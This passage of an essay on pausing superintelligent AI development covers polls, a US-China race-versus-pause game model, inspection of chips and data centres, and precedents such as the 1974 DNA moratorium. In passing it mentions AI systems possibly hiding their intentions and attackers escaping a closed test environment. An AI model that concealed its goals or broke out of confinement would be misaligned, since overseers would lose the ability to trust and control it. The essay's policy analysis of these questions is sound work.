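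- In late September, 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- Over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a study that Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, described on 30 October.

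People who support caution about AI do not necessarily support a ban. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll that asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. Most pairs were presented with the strongest objection to each policy. The voters came from online panels that people choose to join, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21. But when the only alternative was no regulation, they chose a temporary ban by 63 percent to 17. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

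These results are more consistent than they first appear. The 34 percent who would allow superintelligence after proof of safety want a very strict standard, and pollsters can count them as supporters of either a ban or regulation. Most Americans seem to want something between a ban and regulation, closer to pacing or a conditional postponement than to a permanent prohibition.

### What the answers can justify

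The polls are good evidence against the claim that the public wants a race. They also give elected politicians a legitimate reason to act, since voters are entitled to decide how much risk to accept from companies in their own country. But public support alone can't make a delay effective, and the polls aren't evidence of whether safety research would succeed.

The polls also don't show what risk people would accept, because none of their questions had respondents weigh a specific chance of extinction against a specific delay. Some of the opposition may also have little to do with extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents an economic model in which households would rationally pay to halt AI because they can't insure themselves against losing income to it. Owning a share of the profits might resolve that objection, but it wouldn't win over people who fear for their lives.

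All of these polls were also American, and the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population. A worldwide poll might show less opposition if Jones is right that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth. It might instead show more opposition if people elsewhere expected American companies to keep most of the gains.

Surveys of experts address how large the danger is, not whether the public consents to it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, compared with the machine-learning researchers' median of 5 percent. People who think the danger is large are more likely to work on it, so neither figure comes from a neutral group. Even an accurate estimate would not entitle researchers to accept the risk for everyone else, just as a surgeon who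 knows the odds still needs the patient's consent.

Pollsters could learn more by asking people to choose between specific options. They could ask one random group to choose between a launch next year with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and a launch in ten years with a 1 percent chance, and explain how many people might die waiting for better medicine. Other groups would see different risks and waits. If pollsters did this in many countries, and included old and ill people as well as the young and healthy, the results would show whether most people's choices fit Bostrom's models or whether, as Häggström expects, most people refuse even a 1 percent risk.

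## Whether a delay would hold, and whether it would end

Even if most people preferred to wait, no government could make its rivals wait too. Some opponents of delay therefore expect any postponement to collapse. Others fear that a delay would work so well that nobody would ever end it.

### The fear of stopping alone

If the United States stops and China continues, China may build a superintelligence first and gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. Each country then has a reason to keep going whatever the other does, even if both would be better off stopping together. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this argument against the October 2025 call for a ban. Roussel and colleagues recount that the institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap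 to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, compares maintaining a pause to eliminating tax havens. Most governments want to get rid of tax havens, but they survive because any country that cuts its taxes attracts money from the rest. A country that broke a ban on advanced AI could gain far more. But a tax haven takes no risk by cheating, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else.

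### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model that shared danger in a game where two states each choose once between racing and pausing. (Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.) A state that pauses keeps working towards superintelligence, but more slowly and with every precaution. It may still get there first, in which case nothing goes wrong. If a state that raced gets there first, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both.

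The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − *W* if the rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1
- −*C* for a catastrophe, whoever causes it

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing, so *W* is 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. In one of the paper's settings, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 percent chance. Since 85 percent of its wins are safe, its payoff is

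0.82 × 0.85 − 0.82 × 0.15 × *C*

The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a ban have in mind.

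When *C* is 3, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. Neither has a reason to break an agreement, but each has to trust the other to keep it. When *C* is 10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

A state gains by keeping its side of a mutual pause when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15 ÷ σ</sup>) × *L* − 1

Here *L* is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and σ (sigma) measures how unpredictable the race is. The table uses a σ of 0.1, for which *C* must be at least 1.59. That means the state must prefer certain defeat to a gamble with a 39 percent chance of catastrophe and a 61 percent chance of victory. To pause while its rival raced, it would have to prefer certain defeat even to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of victory.

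Many people would refuse both gambles, but governments have taken large risks to avoid giving way. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Ted Sorensen.

A state that is behind has more reason to cheat. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause, it should keep the agreement as long as *C* is at least 0.39, but its rival should do so only if *C* is at least 2.8. With a bigger lead, the leader may pause while its rival races to overtake it. A promise to share the benefits, such as new medicines and technology, could help a pause last. If the loser in an even race still got 30 percent of what the winner got, the threshold for *C* would fall from 1.59 to 0.81.

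A pause is easier to sustain in the game than it would be in the real world, because the game assumes that pausing removes all the danger. If a win by a state that had paused still carried a 5 percent risk, and nothing else changed, the threshold for an even race would rise from 1.59 to about 2.7. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when people are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. But their formulas assume that somebody always builds it, so σ actually measures how hard it is to predict the winner.

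They believe governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite as evidence the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. Those steps required little of those governments, and none limited what anyone could build.

### How much time the American lead allows

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the output of better ones. They also use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would have to make more of their progress on their own.

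A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to distil or steal. The AI Futures Project doubts that American companies could stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if the United States raced to build superhuman AI, China might have it almost as soon as an American company did. A country that slowed down while tightening its security could even increase its lead.

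These are rough estimates from a group that favours pacing. If they are about right, the United States could slow down alone for roughly a year, and it could speed up again if China seemed about to take the lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and the second year may require Chinese cooperation. A postponement of decades would require that cooperation almost from the start.

If the United States slowed down, China might choose to do the same. Its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of a superintelligence, and an actual slowdown would be better evidence of American sincerity than a statement would be. But if they saw the slowdown as a chance to take the lead, they would speed up, and nobody can tell in advance which they would do.

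### How Washington and Beijing responded

Neither government welcomed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. According to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, which has the same title as the employees' letter, President Trump rejected slowing down, arguing that China would rapidly catch up. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for stirring up fears of things that wouldn't happen.

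In the game's terms, Trump was saying that the winner's advantage is large and catastrophe is unlikely, and a government that believes both will race. His view may change if the evidence does, and later that month he did sign the voluntary safety accord.

A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. He was responding to proposals that came with Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo rejected that framing, but his words don't show whether Beijing would refuse a slowdown on equal terms. An American president who wanted such a slowdown would probably have to stop presenting it as a way to stay ahead.

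### What inspectors could check

Each side would want proof that the other had stopped, but the proof wouldn't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. For the evenly matched states discussed earlier, with *C* at 1, racing in secret is worth 0.57 and keeping the agreement is worth 0.50. If inspectors caught the cheating early and the other state then raced too, the cheating state would get only 0.28. A 25 percent chance of being caught would therefore be enough to make cheating worse than keeping the agreement. For a trailing state with a 27 percent chance of winning, the chance of being caught would have to be nearly 50 percent. Both figures assume that inspectors catch the cheating state before it has gained a useful head start.

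Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The AI Futures Project suggests network taps, which monitor the data passing between machines, and proofs built into software. Companies would struggle to fool the software without tampering with their own hardware. But a government could do that, or interfere with equipment before delivery, so an international agreement would need checks built into the hardware.

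Those checks are not ready. If the two countries agreed to pause tomorrow, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could verify that the other was using its chips only to serve customers. With preparation, engineers could refit data centres to run existing models but not train new ones. AI systems might also do some of the auditing, since inspectors can wipe an AI's memory afterwards to protect company secrets. The countries would still have to agree on which auditors to trust and search for undeclared chips.

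The history of nuclear testing shows how much a pause depends on whether outsiders can detect violations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty held much better. It covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away, and underground tests continued for decades.

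Research ideas are harder to detect than explosions. A few people can improve an algorithm with ordinary computers, and a government can employ them at a secret site. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them for nearly two decades.

Cheaper computing would gradually make the inspectors' job harder. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reports that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. In computer vision, better algorithms have also halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months, though that estimate is very uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would cost $10 billion to train today and that a group could hide a $1 million project. If both trends continued, the cost would fall to $1 million in about eight years. If a research ban stopped all improvement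 in algorithms, the fall would take about 33 years.

The essay concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. In a scenario it takes from Bostrom's work on dangerous technologies, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones while officers watch for forbidden activity. The example of falling costs suggests that such measures would become tempting only late in a long delay. A pause of a few years could rely on monitoring large data centres.

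### How a temporary pause could become permanent

An agreement that held might never end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could harden into a "permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without formally making it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Leaders might say "not today" each time the launch date arrived. They would rarely be very old or very ill, so they would lose little by waiting, and their successors would be in the same position.

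Successive generations could keep postponing the launch, but Bostrom's timing models give them a reason to stop waiting. In the version with a realistic death rate for today's population, a government that repeated the calculation every year would launch once the risk had fallen to about 6 percent. If research stalled before then, further waiting would gain almost nothing, so under the model it would be better to launch at once unless the risk was still extremely high. Bostrom also expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries mainly about a single dominant power, or an international body that could set the date as it pleased.

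*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. It argues that if companies must prove a system safe, they may be unable to do so in six months or even decades, because nobody can yet rule out that an AI is hiding its intentions. People who want to protect their jobs might also take over a campaign for a pause and keep it going. The estimate is one person's guess, but the point about proof is sound and applies to some of the conditions campaigners have proposed.

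Investors could end AI progress without any law. In November 2026 wolajacy argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that progress depends on steadily improving chips and huge investment. Investment depends on momentum, which would be hard to regain after a pause, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

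A sudden halt would probably frighten investors, many of whom have paid for growth that depends on better models. But companies could keep selling the models they have. Even if investment fell by 90% and stayed there, cheaper chips alone would restore the old amount of computing in seven to ten years at the historical rate, and better algorithms have been a third source of progress. The delay would be serious, and perhaps longer than anyone intended, but not permanent. AI research has also recovered from two earlier AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

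Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, had rejected the worry that a delay could become permanent three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She writes that for ever is a long time, and that people will probably not forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She also objects to the assumption that people today must decide because those who come later won't be able to.

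Nobody would forget the technology during a delay. But a society can remember a technology and still not use it, because officials, voters or companies with something to lose keep rejecting it.

### What earlier moratoriums did

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments. The voluntary halt had lasted about seven months, and official American guidelines followed in 1976. The halt seems to have done little harm to the field, and by 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

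The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a short pause that ends on time. The biologists could resume work in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. AI developers can confine a model, but they have no method as dependable. For example, the Hugging Face attackers got out of a closed test environment. The biologists were also a small community, funded mostly by governments and universities, and waiting a few months did not put anyone at risk of bankruptcy or military defeat.

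Limits on human cloning and on editing the human germline (changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that children inherit) have lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries also ban producing children from edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. According to the essay on an indefinite pause, there is no sign of when either kind of ban will end.

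The bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing have probably done little harm, though this is hard to measure. Few people want a clone, and many couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Scientists have continued related research, and in 2023 regulators approved the first treatment that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR on a patient's own blood cells. This supports the case for forbidding superintelligence while letting other AI continue. But cloning a person gives a country no military or economic advantage, so governments have little reason to cheat. The world also survived He Jiankui's breach of the gene-editing rules, but it might not survive a similar breach with superintelligence.

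Nuclear power is the most worrying precedent for anyone who expects an AI pause to end. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the German government suspended its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. None of them reopened, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. Germany burned more coal than it would have with the reactors running, which added to air pollution and carbon emissions. The pause became permanent partly because many Germans had wanted to abandon nuclear power long before the accident. Many people already dislike AI, so an AI pause could also become permanent.

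The United States never banned new reactors, yet its nuclear capacity has been flat since about 1990, as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes. The essay attributes this to regulators who could keep adding requirements, though cheap natural gas and builders' enormous cost overruns also contributed. The technology survived the slowdown. China kept building reactors, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed reactor that its owner plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

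Grace's reply therefore holds up over half a century, but that doesn't help someone who wants a cure within ten years. Nuclear power also had substitutes, so Germans could give up their reactors and still have electricity. People who gave up superintelligence might have no other way to get what it offers, and might push harder to end the ban. On the other hand, reactors survived partly because some countries kept building them, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave no such country to show the others what they were missing.

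### Other ways a pause could backfire

Some of the risks on Bostrom's list would arise even if a pause held and later ended. Governments might exempt national security work, which would move AI development from companies to armed forces. Military projects are more secretive and more focused on weapons, and they might be less skilled at alignment. A president or general with sole access to advanced AI could also use it to seize power. An international agreement that covered military projects would reduce this danger, but armed forces are the organisations least likely to admit foreign inspectors.

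A delay could push AI development to countries or companies that care less about safety. If a government accused a rival of cheating, the dispute might lead to war. Even calling for a pause could persuade governments that AI is a decisive weapon and make them race harder.

The enforcement system might outlast the pause, and people who had spent years reporting their colleagues and submitting to searches might be slow to trust one another again. The essay on an indefinite pause gives the example of East Germany, where decades of communist rule still influence how people vote. A milder version of the same problem is a set of rules that keeps companies filling in forms but does nothing about the real dangers.

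A pause might also come too early. If nothing bad happened, people could decide that it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. The AI Futures Project expects instead that one pause would make the next easier, because governments would already know how to do it and would have set a precedent. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the pause visibly achieved. A pause that produced a published safety method, or exposed a hidden fault in a model, would be easier to repeat than one in which chips stood idle.

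Bostrom also worries that people who call for a pause will lose credibility if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows. The March 2023 letter is a partial test of this, because no leading lab paused and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, more than a thousand employees of the same companies asked for the tools needed to slow down, so the letter doesn't seem to have discredited later campaigns. Bostrom accepts that even a failed call could bring more money for safety research.

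A delay could fail in most of these ways but not all, and some of the remedies conflict. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company that is ahead to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause is almost impossible to make permanent, but it may last only a few months. A worldwide ban with strict inspection could last for decades, and would be the hardest to end.

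### Terms that answer particular worries

Lawmakers and negotiators could write some protection against each danger into the agreement:

| Worry | Term that would help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A rival races in secret | Inspection of chips and data centres, with an agreed response to cheating | Small projects and new algorithms |
| The pause becomes permanent | An expiry date, unless governments vote to renew | Rivals can prepare to race on that date |
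| No system is ever safe enough | A stated level of acceptable risk, instead of proof of safety | Assessors may not be able to measure the risk |
| The pause achieves nothing | Required spending on safety research and a yearly report on progress | Companies may label other work as safety research |
| Investment collapses | Permission to keep selling existing models | Investors may still leave |
| Surveillance outlasts the pause | Enforcement powers that end when the pause does | A government may find another excuse to keep them |

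An exit condition works only if somebody can tell when developers have met it. The October 2025 statement calls for "broad scientific consensus", which would allow a determined minority to block an end to the delay forever, or governments to declare a consensus when it suited them. A better condition would specify the tests a system had to pass, who would judge the results and how much risk they would accept. It should also specify what happens if the risk stops falling. If researchers learned nothing useful for five years, governments would have a reason to change the research, or to admit that the delay was no longer making a launch safer.

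Setting an expiry date means choosing who can end the agreement. If both countries must vote to renew it, either can restart the race by refusing, so someone who mainly fears extinction should prefer an agreement that continues until both vote to end it. Under that rule, however, either country can keep superintelligence from everyone, as each could with its veto under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so someone who mainly fears a permanent ban should prefer the renewal vote. As a compromise, the agreement could continue for, say, ten years unless both countries voted to end it, and after that both would have to renew it every two or three years. If inspections continued until the last day, each country would still have time to see the other preparing to leave.
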